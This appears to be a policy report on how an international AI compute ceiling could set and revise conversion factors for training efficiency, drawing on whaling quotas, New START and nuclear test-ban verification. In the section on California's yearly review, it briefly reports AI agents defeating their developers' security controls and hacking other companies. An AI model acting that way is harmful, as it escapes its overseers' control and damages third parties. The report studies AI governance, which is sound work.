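The two states would swap sides if the agreement used a single yearly factor for everyone. For example, raising that factor from 2 to 4 would lower the limit from 2×10^25 to 10^25 raw FLOP. A's largest run would shrink by half, but B would lose nothing because it never had the chips for a run above the new limit.

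| Proposed change | A's largest run (raw FLOP) | B's largest run (raw FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for B's methods rises from 4 to 8 | 2×10^25, unchanged | Falls from 10^25 to 5×10^24 |
| Yearly factor for everyone rises from 2 to 4 | Falls from 2×10^25 to 10^25 | 10^25, unchanged |
| Factor for B's methods rises from 4 to 8, and the ceiling doubles | Rises from 2×10^25 to 4×10^25, if A buys more chips | 10^25, unchanged |

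The last row shows a deal that both states could accept. B agrees to the correct factor, and in return the parties double the ceiling to 8×10^25 effective FLOP. B's developers can then continue exactly as before, and A's can train larger models. The deal makes the official table more accurate but weakens the agreement. If states vote on factors and ceilings together, they will be tempted to settle their disagreements this way.

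Most member states would have no developer near the compute ceiling, so a high factor would not limit their developers, but they would still share the risks of a low one. They might therefore vote for high factors, though they might also trade their votes for benefits such as access to models or chips.

### The blue whale unit

Whaling nations used an official conversion table for about 40 years. In the Antarctic season of 1930–31, whalers killed more than 40,000 whales and produced more oil than they could sell. The companies agreed to limit production, which required a way to compare species of very different sizes. Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, explains that they compared them by oil. They assumed that a blue whale, the largest species, yielded about 110 barrels, and calculated equivalents for the others:

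1 blue whale unit = 1 blue whale = 2 fin whales = 2.5 humpback whales = 6 sei whales

British companies insisted on a quota counted in whales instead of barrels of oil, because it would give crews a reason to extract all of it from each carcass.

Governments adopted the unit in 1944, when they agreed on the first overall limit for the Antarctic. Gambell (1993) says in *International Management of Whales and Whaling* that they wanted a simple system that did not discriminate between companies or nations. Norway proposed a limit of 16,000 units a season, the United States 15,000 and the United Kingdom 20,000. They settled on 16,000, about two-thirds of the average catch before the war. Holt says they all cared more about setting a limit than about the exact figure. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), created under a 1946 convention, inherited the unit and the limit.

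A limit of 16,000 units allowed whalers to kill 16,000 blue whales, 32,000 fin whales, 96,000 sei whales or any equivalent mixture. It did not protect species that were becoming rare. Fleets raced each other for a share of the total, and a blue whale yielded as much oil as two fin whales but took only one chase. Fin whales were still common enough to pay for the voyage, so crews could keep killing the few blue whales they met long after blue whales had become too scarce to support an industry of their own.

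Blue whales made up 80% to 90% of the units caught in the early 1930s, but only 8% to 11% between 1955 and 1963. The total stayed near 15,000 units for most of those later years because whalers caught more fin whales. A genetic study, *Circumpolar Diversity and Geographic Differentiation of mtDNA*, cites estimates that there were 235,000 to 307,000 Antarctic blue whales before modern whaling and fewer than 400 in 1972. Much of that decline came before 1944, and illegal Soviet whaling added to it later, so the unit was only one of the causes.

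The ratios also became outdated. By the 1960s meat was worth more than oil, and Holt judges that the ratios considerably undervalued sei whales as a source of meat. Six sei whales still used up only one unit. The species had been a negligible part of the catch, but for three seasons it made up 60% to 70% of the units. Whalers switched mainly because the larger species were running out, but the sei whale's low official value made the switch more attractive. Developers would likewise have a reason to move to whichever training method the official table undervalued most.

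Scientists repeatedly asked for a separate limit for each species. In 1956 a scientific subcommittee recommended limits of 1,500 blue whales, 1,250 humpbacks and 26,000 fin whales, and the IWC replied that such limits were impractical. In 1963 it still considered the blue whale unit the only method it could administer. Separate limits alone would not have been enough, though. At around 15,000 units a season, whalers were killing roughly 1,200 to 1,650 blue whales a year, so a limit of 1,500 would hardly have reduced the blue whale catch.

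The IWC finally decided in 1971 to replace the unit with a limit for each species, and did so from the 1972–73 season. Species limits had already worked in the North Pacific, and in 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to all commercial whaling. By then the IWC had banned hunting blue whales and humpbacks in the Antarctic, so the unit covered little more than fin and sei whales.

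Effective compute could hide a dangerous ability, much as the blue whale unit hid the decline of a species. Two training recipes could both have a factor of 4 on a broad index of tests, even if one has a gain of about 4 on every test and the other has a gain of 3 on most tests but 30 on tests of cyberattack skills, which count for little in the index. Under a ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP, a run with either recipe could use 10^25 raw FLOP. For cyberattack skills, the run with the second recipe would be equivalent to 3×10^26 FLOP with the baseline recipe, more than seven times the ceiling. The parties could prevent this by calculating a separate factor for each dangerous ability and applying the highest, or by setting separate limits on models' abilities.

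### How whaling states opted out

The IWC could change its limits by a three-quarters majority of the members voting. Any government then had 90 days to object. If one did, the others had at least another 90 days to object. The change bound every government that had not objected. Gambell doubts that states would have approved the convention without this escape clause.

When one government objected, others tended to follow. In 1955 the IWC voted to lower the limit to 14,500 units from the 1956–57 season. The Netherlands objected, and seven other governments followed, including Norway, Japan and the United Kingdom, presumably because they did not want to restrain their own fleets while a competitor carried on. In 1958 all five countries with Antarctic factory fleets objected to a limit of 14,500, and an earlier limit of 15,000 applied instead.

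States could also leave. Norway and the Netherlands withdrew in 1959 because the five countries could not agree on how to divide the catch, and the Netherlands did not return until 1962. The Dutch had only one fleet, so they needed to know their exact share before they could accept a lower total. Norway had several fleets and could retire one. A state with a single leading AI developer might likewise fight harder over one factor than a state with several developers that use different methods. It could also leave, since Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

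In 1960 the IWC appointed three scientists, including Holt, from countries that did not take part in Antarctic whaling to estimate how many whales the fleets could safely catch. It promised to match its catch limit to their findings by July 1964. In 1963 they reported that blue whales and humpbacks needed complete protection and that the fin whale population could support a catch of only about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units.

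Governments then proposed limits of 4,000, 10,000 and 12,000 units. Many delegates who wanted 4,000 voted for 10,000 because they expected the whaling countries to object to anything lower. An objection would have returned the limit to 15,000, more than the fleets could catch. The IWC adopted 10,000, the limit never went back to 15,000, and the fleets caught only 8,429 units.

In 1964 the whaling countries rejected the cuts that the scientists recommended, as Gulland also records in *The Plight of the Whales*. Gulland had joined the original three scientists by then. The other members would not vote for a limit far above the scientific advice, so no proposal won three-quarters of the votes. There was no fallback, so the next season had no official limit, only a voluntary one of 8,000 units.

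Holt and Gulland were describing the rejection of their own advice, but Gambell, who worked for the IWC, also concludes that the whaling countries kept the limit far too high. The problem continued after the IWC dropped the blue whale unit. For the 1973–74 season, it set a limit of 5,000 for the small minke whale. Japan and the Soviet Union objected, allowed themselves 4,000 each, and together exceeded the limit by more than 50%.

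An opt-out would cause similar trouble in an AI agreement. If the parties raised a method's factor from 4 to 8 and one state objected, developers there could use twice as much raw compute as foreign competitors with the same method. Other governments would face pressure to object too. Companies might also move their largest runs to the objecting state, as some whaling companies registered ships in countries with looser rules.

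### One bomber, one warhead

States sometimes agree to a number they know is wrong. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. The two countries counted the actual number of warheads on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out that the bombers could carry 6 to 20 weapons each, depending on the type.

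The Arms Control Association calls the bomber rule "somewhat arbitrary" but explains that the method used for missiles, counting the weapons actually loaded, would have found almost none because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers. An accurate count of the weapons available for bombers would have required inspecting storage sites, which is more intrusive than counting aircraft.

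The error was large. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* lists 44 B-52 and 16 B-2 nuclear-capable bombers in the American force at the time. The rule counted these 60 aircraft as 60 warheads, but at 6 to 20 weapons each they could have carried between 360 and 1,200. This left room for 1,490 warheads on missiles. If each bomber had counted as ten, there would have been room for only 950. The Federation of American Scientists objected to the rule because it left more room for missiles, which reach their targets much faster than bombers do.

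Both governments could accept the error because they knew roughly how large it was. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) notes that the United States could still track Russia's bombers with its own surveillance, and had learned during 15 years under START I, an earlier treaty, what they could carry. START I had also undercounted bomber weapons. Both countries had bombers, so both benefited from the rule, and neither could quickly build many more bombers.

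A conversion factor that was too low would be harder to tolerate, because governments can count a rival's aircraft by satellite but cannot see how efficient its secret training methods are. The error would also favour whichever side improved its methods faster. A deliberately rough number might still work for a technique that both sides used and that had stopped improving.

New START also set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which American and Russian officials discussed compliance and practical problems. The commission could agree to change the treaty's protocol and annexes, which contained the detailed definitions and inspection procedures, without a formal amendment, but only if the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. The bomber rule was in Article III of the treaty itself, and any change to it would have altered how many warheads each side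 could deploy, so it would have required an amendment ratified by both countries.

The same restriction would prevent a commission from revising conversion factors, because every revision changes how much compute someone may use. An AI agreement would have to give its commission explicit power over the factors. Even then, a two-member commission can do nothing if one member stays away. Russia called off a session of the New START commission in late 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following year.

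New START's limits and counting rules lapsed when the treaty expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that the United States and Russia could add warheads to their existing forces relatively quickly.

### What applies while states disagree

The precedents use five kinds of decision rule. They differ in how easy it is to block a change, but under all of them at least one state can keep using the old value during a deadlock.

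| Decision rule | Speed | Who can block a change | Value during a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (Wassenaar export controls) | Slow if any member has doubts | Any member | The old value |
| Veto (MIRI's draft) | Fast if both governments agree | The United States or China | The old value, once any 30-day emergency change lapses |
| Qualified majority (Montreal Protocol adjustments) | Months | More than a third of the states voting, or half of either the developed or the developing ones | The old value |
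| Adoption unless someone objects (chemical weapons schedules) | Fixed deadlines, about a year in all | One state can delay it, but blocking takes more than a third of the votes | The old value |
| Opt-out (whaling) | Three to six months after a three-quarters vote | Over a quarter of the votes can stop adoption, and any state can exempt itself | The old value for objectors, the new one for everyone else |

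In AI, keeping the old factor during a deadlock would reward whoever had the newest methods. Suppose state B's methods have an accurate factor of 4 when a deadlock begins, and B's developers then make them three times as efficient within a year. The accurate factor is now 12, but the official one is still 4. B may continue to use 10^25 raw FLOP, which is now worth 1.2×10^26 effective FLOP, three times the ceiling of 4×10^25. State A, whose older methods have not improved, stays at the ceiling. B gains more each month without a decision, so it has a reason to delay by asking for more studies, disputing the tests and missing meetings.

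The incentive reverses if the agreement treats B's improved methods as new and gives them a high default factor until the parties approve a rating. B would then want a quick vote, and A could hold B back by delaying it. The value that applies during a deadlock therefore determines which side benefits from stalling.

The worst choice would be to let the factors expire without replacements. If the table lapsed but the ceiling stayed, every method would in effect have a factor of 1. If B had the chips, it could then use up to 4×10^25 raw FLOP, equivalent to 4.8×10^26 at a true gain of 12.

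The agreement could also let old factors rise automatically until the parties agree on new ones. If B's factor doubled each year, it would reach 8 after one year, and B could then reach only 1.5 times the ceiling instead of three times. If B's methods had not improved at all, the increase would halve its permitted compute, but B could end the deadlock by supplying evidence that the true gain was still 4. An automatic increase would be harsher on a state whose rivals refused to accept its good evidence.

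The parties could instead apply the experts' latest estimate provisionally, until enough states voted to replace it. A state could then gain from a deadlock only to the extent that the estimate was wrong. States would keep the final vote, but a state that wanted a different number would have to win that vote, not just block it. This seems the best of the options, although governments might feel that it gave the experts most of the power they had meant to keep for themselves.

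A cap might make provisional changes easier to accept. For example, the parties could agree that no factor may more than double without a vote. If the experts estimated B's gain at 12, the factor would rise from 4 to 8 immediately, and the states would vote on the rest. The cap would also strengthen the position of states that wanted an accurate number. They could refuse any offer below 8, because the factor would stay at 8 if the states failed to agree. If it would stay at 4 instead, they might have to settle for 5, as the delegates who wanted 4,000 whale units settled for 10,000.

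## How often should factors change, and which training runs would a change cover?

Official factors would go out of date quickly, but changing them often would disrupt training runs that take months. If methods improve tenfold a year, a factor that is correct on 1 January would be half the true value by late April, when a run that started in January might still be going. The parties would have to decide how often to revise the table, and whether a revision also covers runs in progress and existing models.

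### The cost of an outdated table

Suppose training methods become g times as efficient each year, and the parties revise the table every T years. If the factors are correct on the day of each revision, true effective compute can be up to g^T times the official figure just before the next revision.

| Time between revisions | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
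| Six months | 1.7× | 3.2× | 7.7× |
| One year | 3× | 10× | 60× |
| Four years | 81× | 10,000× | 13 million× |

With revisions every four years, a ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP could allow runs worth 3.2×10^27, even at the slowest of these rates.

The rates are estimated from past progress, when companies could do research freely, and the highest rate measures how fast latecomers catch up. An agreement that restricted research might slow progress to, say, 1.5× a year, and a four-year-old table would then be wrong by a factor of about 5. Progress could also speed up if AI systems did the research. Barnett warns that such systems could improve algorithms rapidly just by running, without any large training run, and that restricting human researchers would then be far less effective. At 100× a year, even a table revised every 30 days would be wrong by almost 1.5×.

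These figures are upper limits, because they assume that developers can adopt every improvement without their official factor changing. That assumption holds if one factor, set yearly, applies to everyone. With a table of techniques, a new technique would get the high default, so only improvements to techniques already in the table would go uncounted. A factor measured before each run would be nearly up to date when the run began.

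But a table is always somewhat out of date by the day it takes effect. If efficiency improves 3× a year and testing, consultation and voting take six months, a new factor is 1.7× too low at the start and 5.2× too low when the next yearly revision arrives. The first table would be out of date too. MIRI assumes that its agreement would take effect one to two years after drafting, and by then a run of any given size could be worth three to nine times as much.

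The parties could offset some of this by setting factors for a future date. Erben and colleagues suggest something similar for the AI Act's threshold. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months should allow for a doubling. If efficiency improves 3× a year and the parties set each year's factors for the middle of that year, the factors would start 1.7× too high and end 1.7× too low.

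They could also choose the largest error they will accept, k, and work out the interval from it:

T = log k ÷ log g

To keep the error below 2×, whoever sets the conversion factors would have to revise the table about every 7.6 months if efficiency improves 3× a year, every 3.6 months at 10×, and every two months at 60×.

### California's yearly review

California's main law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

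The department must consider how easily developers can tell, before they start training, whether a definition will apply to them. It must also aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. The same criteria would suit conversion factors, and a factor that changed during a run would fail the first criterion.

The department can only advise the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General update a definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). An ordinary bill that passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation behind it. A yearly review can therefore produce rules based on evidence well over a year old.

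In August 2026, the state's tracking page for the review, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed. The Governor began a separate review after AI agents defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

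The recommendations came out on 18 November, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include safety standards set by the state, a power to order emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The order had called for a broader definition of the incidents that companies must report, but not for a new compute threshold.

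The unplanned review took two months and finished before the first scheduled one was due. A treaty with yearly revisions would probably also need a way to act between them. But *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), points out that a rushed response can entrench a policy that doesn't work, while a late one leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Under a compute ceiling, developers could keep training under the old factors while that evidence accumulated.

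### Runs in progress

Developers commit to a training run's design and hardware long before the run ends. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan the infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, design the model 1 to 3 months before, and commit the chips in the final two weeks before training starts. A table of conversion factors revised every two months would change up to three times during a six-month run.

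Suppose a developer has used 8×10^24 of its permitted 10^25 raw FLOP when new tests raise its factor from 4 to 8, which cuts the limit to 5×10^24. The run was lawful when it began but now exceeds the limit by 60%.

The parties could let a run already under way keep its old factor. Developers could then plan with confidence, but they would have a reason to start runs before each revision. A developer could do a tiny amount of training the day before a revision and almost all of it afterwards. SB 53 covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a model and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. That wording helps the state identify developers early, but in a treaty it would let them claim an old factor for a run that had barely begun.

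A stricter rule could date the run from when the developer commits its chips and fixes its configuration. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the European Commission at this point, because their estimates are reliable by then and most of the compute is still unused. The registered plan would state the recipe, the raw FLOP and the end date. Inspectors could also reject plans that together required more compute than the developer's chips could deliver, so that developers couldn't reserve the old factor for dozens of future runs.

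The old factor would need an expiry date too. MIRI calculates that 16 H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small cluster could keep an old factor for two years. Erben and colleagues also expect that some developers may update their models continuously, with no clear end to training. The parties could let the old factor last for six months and count any later compute at the new one:

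E = (old factor × C before the change) + (new factor × C after the change)

If the developer in the example reached that point after 8×10^24 raw FLOP, it would have used 3.2×10^25 effective FLOP. The remaining 8×10^24 effective FLOP would allow another 10^24 raw FLOP at a factor of 8.

Alternatively, the rules could require every run to stop at the new limit. This controls capability better but rewards speed. If a second developer with the same method had used only 3×10^24 raw FLOP, it could continue to 5×10^24 and finish at the ceiling. The first developer would have to stop at once, but its model would already be worth 6.4×10^25 in baseline terms. Companies would rent extra chips to get as far as possible before each revision. A company could also time the release of evidence about a method to interrupt a competitor's run. Stopping early wastes some compute, because developers usually choose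 a run's settings to suit its full length.

Waivers would let officials decide each case separately. The strongest argument for a waiver would be the money already spent. A developer that expected a revision could therefore start a large run and sign expensive contracts to improve its case, and its government would probably support the request. The parties could make waivers less attractive by requiring outside tests before anyone used the model and by deducting the excess compute from the developer's next run.

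Whether a new factor should apply to a run that has already begun depends on why the factor changed. If a yearly factor rises because researchers have found better methods, a run that began earlier doesn't use those methods, and its old factor is still right. If new tests show that the run's own recipe saves more compute than anyone thought, the old factor was wrong from the start. The parties could let runs keep their factors through yearly increases but apply large corrections immediately. Inspectors would then have to make sure that developers did not add new methods to a run that kept its old factor.

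### Models already trained

Applying a new factor to finished models could put some of them above the ceiling, but the parties could do little about those models. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Anyone with access can copy the model, so a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, and an order to delete would mainly affect developers who obeyed it.

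Erben and colleagues foresee a related problem in the AI Act, where lowering the threshold could suddenly bring many older models under the rules. They mention a cutoff based on a model's development date as one solution, though it would complicate the rules. They would prefer to use other regulatory tools before lowering the threshold. MIRI's draft also lets people keep using older models.

If existing models are exempt, developers have a reason to stockpile them by partly training several models before a revision and finishing them later. To prevent this, the parties could count the original training and all later training together, as SB 53 does. Suppose a model has used 5×10^24 raw FLOP at a factor of 4, which puts it at half the ceiling. If the factor rises to 8 and the original training keeps the old factor, the developer may add 2.5×10^24 raw FLOP. If the new factor applies to all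 of the training, the model is already at the ceiling, so the developer may still use it but may not train it further.

Under *Article 111* of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* that the extension also covers modified versions released before the 2025 date. If both the original and the modified version came out later, neither gets extra time. Article 111(3) does not mention new versions of old models, an omission that would be a tempting loophole under a compute ceiling.

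According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines also do not require providers to retrain an older model, or make it unlearn data, where that is not feasible. Providers must instead disclose and justify any missing information. A treaty could likewise require records of how developers trained their older models without requiring changes to the models.

Article 111 has a different rule for AI systems in high-risk uses. Those already on the market are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The original cutoff for this exemption was 2 August 2026. The amended text uses the date the high-risk rules begin to apply, so postponing the rules also exempts more systems. A treaty could avoid this by keeping its cutoff date fixed even if other deadlines moved.

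It is too early to judge the transition for general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the obligations for these models only since 2 August 2026, and the deadline for older models is still eight months away. The arrangement may work tolerably for documentation and testing duties, but a conversion factor left unchanged for two years would be nine times too low by the end if efficiency improved 3× a year.

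### An automatic yearly factor

The parties could write a yearly rate of increase for the factors into the treaty, which would apply unless they replaced it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the Governor vetoed in 2024, had two similar provisions. Its original definition of a covered model would have stayed in force until an agency replaced it, and a dollar threshold would have risen with inflation every year. Training efficiency has no official index like the one for inflation, so the treaty would have to fix a rate in advance.

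An imperfect rate would be much better than none. The error after T years is (actual rate ÷ assumed rate)^T. If the treaty assumes 3× a year and the actual rate is 10×, the official factor is about 120 times too low after four years, compared with 10,000 times too low if it had never changed. If the actual rate is 2×, the factor is about five times too high after four years, and developers would soon ask for a revision.

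Monthly increases would also reduce the rush to start runs before a deadline. A rate of 3× a year is about 10% a month, so a developer that started a month early would gain about 10% more raw compute. One that started a day before a single yearly increase could use three times as much. Each run could keep the factor from its start date, and developers could calculate that factor years ahead.

Automatic increases suit a single factor for the whole industry, or the default for unlisted methods. They make less sense for a recipe that testers have already measured, since it does not become more efficient with age.

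### An emergency change that expires

Even a good forecast would miss a sudden breakthrough. Erben and colleagues suggest combining emergency adjustments with a minimum period between ordinary ones. For example, the parties could revise the table every six months but allow a temporary change at any time if tests suggested that a factor should be at least twice as high.

A temporary change could cover runs in progress at a modest cost. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could pause a run and resume it without losing much work, but they would still pay for idle chips and finish later.

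An emergency change would have to last long enough for testers to repeat the experiments and for the parties to vote. MIRI's 30-day limit might be too short for that. But a 90-day limit would delay a typical run by half its length or more, so developers whose rivals were ahead would have a reason to raise false alarms. The parties could require an independent test before each emergency change and new evidence before each renewal.

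### Revision only at the next step

Factors could instead change only when the parties raised the ceiling, much as revised multipliers under the Kyoto Protocol apply only to later commitments. Developers would then have stable limits between increases.

Few runs would become unlawful, because the ceiling would usually rise at the same time. If the ceiling rises s-fold and a method's factor rises f-fold, the limit on raw compute for runs using that method is multiplied by s ÷ f. For example, if the ceiling quadruples and the factor doubles, a developer may use twice as much raw compute as before. The limit falls only if the factor rises by a larger multiple than the ceiling.

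The weakness is that a step may last a long time. In Finke's plan, the parties might not settle the conditions for raising the ceiling until five years after the agreement begins. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the original factors would be 243 times too low by then. The longer a step lasted, the more the ceiling would loosen, even though the parties had stayed there because they did not yet think it safe to allow more. They could avoid this by revising the factors at the next step or after a fixed time, such as a year, whichever came first.

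## How would a dispute over a contested factor be settled?

Experts could settle most disputes about how much compute a training method saves if they could test it at a scale close to the one that matters. They could not decide which abilities the tests should cover, and they would need inspectors' help if a developer was hiding its methods. The closest precedent is the argument between the United States and the Soviet Union over the size of underground nuclear tests, which lasted from 1976 to 1990, partly because the American government used a conversion formula that overstated the size of Soviet explosions.

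### What states could disagree about

| Subject of the dispute | Example | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Two laboratories test the same recipe and find gains of 3 and 8 | Experts, by repeating the tests together |
| Classification | A developer uses the table's entry for synthetic data, and a rival says the method is distillation | Experts for the facts, lawyers or the parties for the wording |
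| Concealment | A state suspects that a developer declared an older version of its recipe | Inspectors and auditors |
| Value judgement | One state wants coding tests to count for more, another wants biology | The parties |

Experts are best suited to settling measurement disputes, because more experiments can bring the two sides closer. In a classification dispute, experts can establish whether an older model's output shaped the training data, but it is a legal question whether the drafters meant "synthetic data" to cover that case. Further tests do little to resolve a dispute over concealment, because the developer can supply a weaker version of its method than the one it trains with.

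One disagreement can involve several of these subjects. If one state assigns a technique a factor of 3 and a second state assigns it 8, they may have tuned it differently, chosen different benchmarks or tested different versions. An agreement therefore needs a rule for deciding which procedure applies.

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides a river system between India and Pakistan, lists the technical questions that a neutral engineer may decide and sends other disputes to a court of arbitration. If the two countries disagree about whether a question is on the list, the engineer decides that too. This worked for India's Baglihar dam, on which the engineer ruled in 2007, less than two years after being appointed. But in 2016 Pakistan asked for a court and India asked for an engineer over the same two hydroelectric plants. The World Bank, which helps make the appointments, did not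 let either procedure go ahead until 2022.

### A limit that nobody could measure directly

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). From 31 March 1976 it banned underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not come into force until December 1990, but both governments said they were complying in the meantime.

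Neither country could measure explosions at the other's test site, so each relied on seismic waves recorded far away. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how this worked. Seismologists calculated a magnitude from the size of the waves at many stations, then converted it into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions:

Magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

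The United States took A and B from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, because it knew those yields. The official values were secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a version for large Nevada explosions:

log(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

Because the scale is logarithmic, small errors matter. An extra 0.1 in magnitude raises the estimated yield by a third.

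The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the compression waves that seismologists mainly used. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is colder and transmits them better. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore has a higher magnitude than an equally large one in Nevada, and the Nevada formula overestimates its yield. American scientists had seen this effect on their own territory in 1965, when the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

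To correct for the difference, analysts had to subtract something from Soviet magnitudes before using the formula. Evernden and Marsh report that the government chose 0.2 in 1977, although evidence presented at the time pointed to at least 0.40. Their own preferred value for the Kazakhstan site was 0.45. The largest Soviet tests of the following years had magnitudes of about 6.2, which the formula converts as follows:

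| Correction | Magnitude after correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 (official) | 6.0 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

Even the last estimate is above the limit. Evernden and Marsh accepted that a few Soviet tests might have slightly exceeded 150 kilotons, but thought that a small error in the correction or the formula could also explain the high estimates. About as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit when measured the same way. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates will come out higher.

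### How a cautious correction became an accusation

The Air Force's seismic monitoring centre began reporting Soviet yields well above the limit as soon as the two countries started observing it in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. The following year the centre's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that the formula needed correcting. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

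That put a value judgement into a technical number, because the panel preferred false alarms to missed violations. This preference may be sensible for military planning. But if the right correction was 0.45, a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have appeared to be about 310. From 1981 the US government repeatedly used such estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Officials also misused the margin of error. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, so a government planning to cheat could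 not count on an underestimate.

Better data could have narrowed the disagreement much earlier. The treaty's original protocol required each country to disclose the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct area, which would have let the other calibrate its formula. But the exchange depended on ratification, which failed twice in the US Senate, in part because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The countries did not exchange the data until June 1988. An AI agreement could avoid this delay by requiring states to hand over calibration data as soon as they sign.

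Van der Vink and Paine think the argument about accuracy was largely a pretext. The agencies that judged whether the United States could verify a limit also opposed further limits on testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which supported a complete test ban, so their account is not neutral. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that some in the government welcomed long discussions of measurement because these helped them resist a complete ban. A state that disliked a compute ceiling could likewise keep asking for better measurements of the conversion factors.

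### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic readings with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected this to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that seismic methods would be about as accurate once the Soviet test site was calibrated.

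In August and September 1988, each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site. At the American test, the CORRTEX cables indicated 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. American officials said that the true yield was clearly below the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had put it at 140. The excess was within CORRTEX's margin of error, so it was not evidence of cheating, but American officials had treated similar results from Soviet tests as likely violations.

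The Soviet test took place on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two types of seismic wave and estimated 113 kilotons, using calibration curves from before the experiment. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used four stations within 750 km and estimated 118 kilotons. They too used a Nevada formula, but one for waves that travel through the Earth's crust and so largely avoid the hot rock below it. The two estimates differ by only about 4%.

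After the experiment, the Bush administration softened its accusation but did not admit error. In February 1990 it stopped calling the violations "likely", but still said that past evidence suggested some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. It also refused to publish the Soviet yield data, although the Soviet Union had agreed to their release, so outside scientists could not use them to check the official formula.

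The lasting result was a new protocol in 1990, after which the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* then allowed either country to measure any test by the other with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, using cables at the site, seismic stations in the testing country, or both. If a test had an unusual layout, the other side could demand a reference test with a standard layout and use it to calibrate its own distant instruments. A joint commission could agree on improved procedures without amending the treaty.

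The protocol also let inspectors take their measurements home, but to protect secrets it barred them from looking inside the container that held the bomb or seeking documents about its design. American inspectors never used these rights at a Soviet test, because the last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force.

### A joint trial of a training method

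An AI agreement could settle measurement disputes with a similar experiment. Suppose state B's developers use a technique that B rates at 3 and state A rates at 8. Each state would send a team to train models with the baseline and contested methods, on machines that neither state controlled.

Tuning would be the main difficulty. B would gain by tuning its own method badly, and A by tuning the baseline badly. The trial could address this by letting both teams tune both recipes and counting only the best result for each, whoever achieved it. B would then work hard on the baseline and A on the contested method. Tuning its own method badly would help B only if A's team also failed to find better settings.

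The two sides would have to agree on several things before the first run:

- the baseline recipe, the training data and the tests
- the sizes of the runs, for example 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP
- an equal tuning budget for each team
- the method for extending the results to the step ceiling
- a control technique whose factor they both already accept

The control technique would serve the same purpose as the reference test in the 1990 protocol. If both states accept a factor of 2 for the control technique and the trial gives 1.4, something is wrong with the setup. Each state should also deposit a sealed prediction for each run size, which would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

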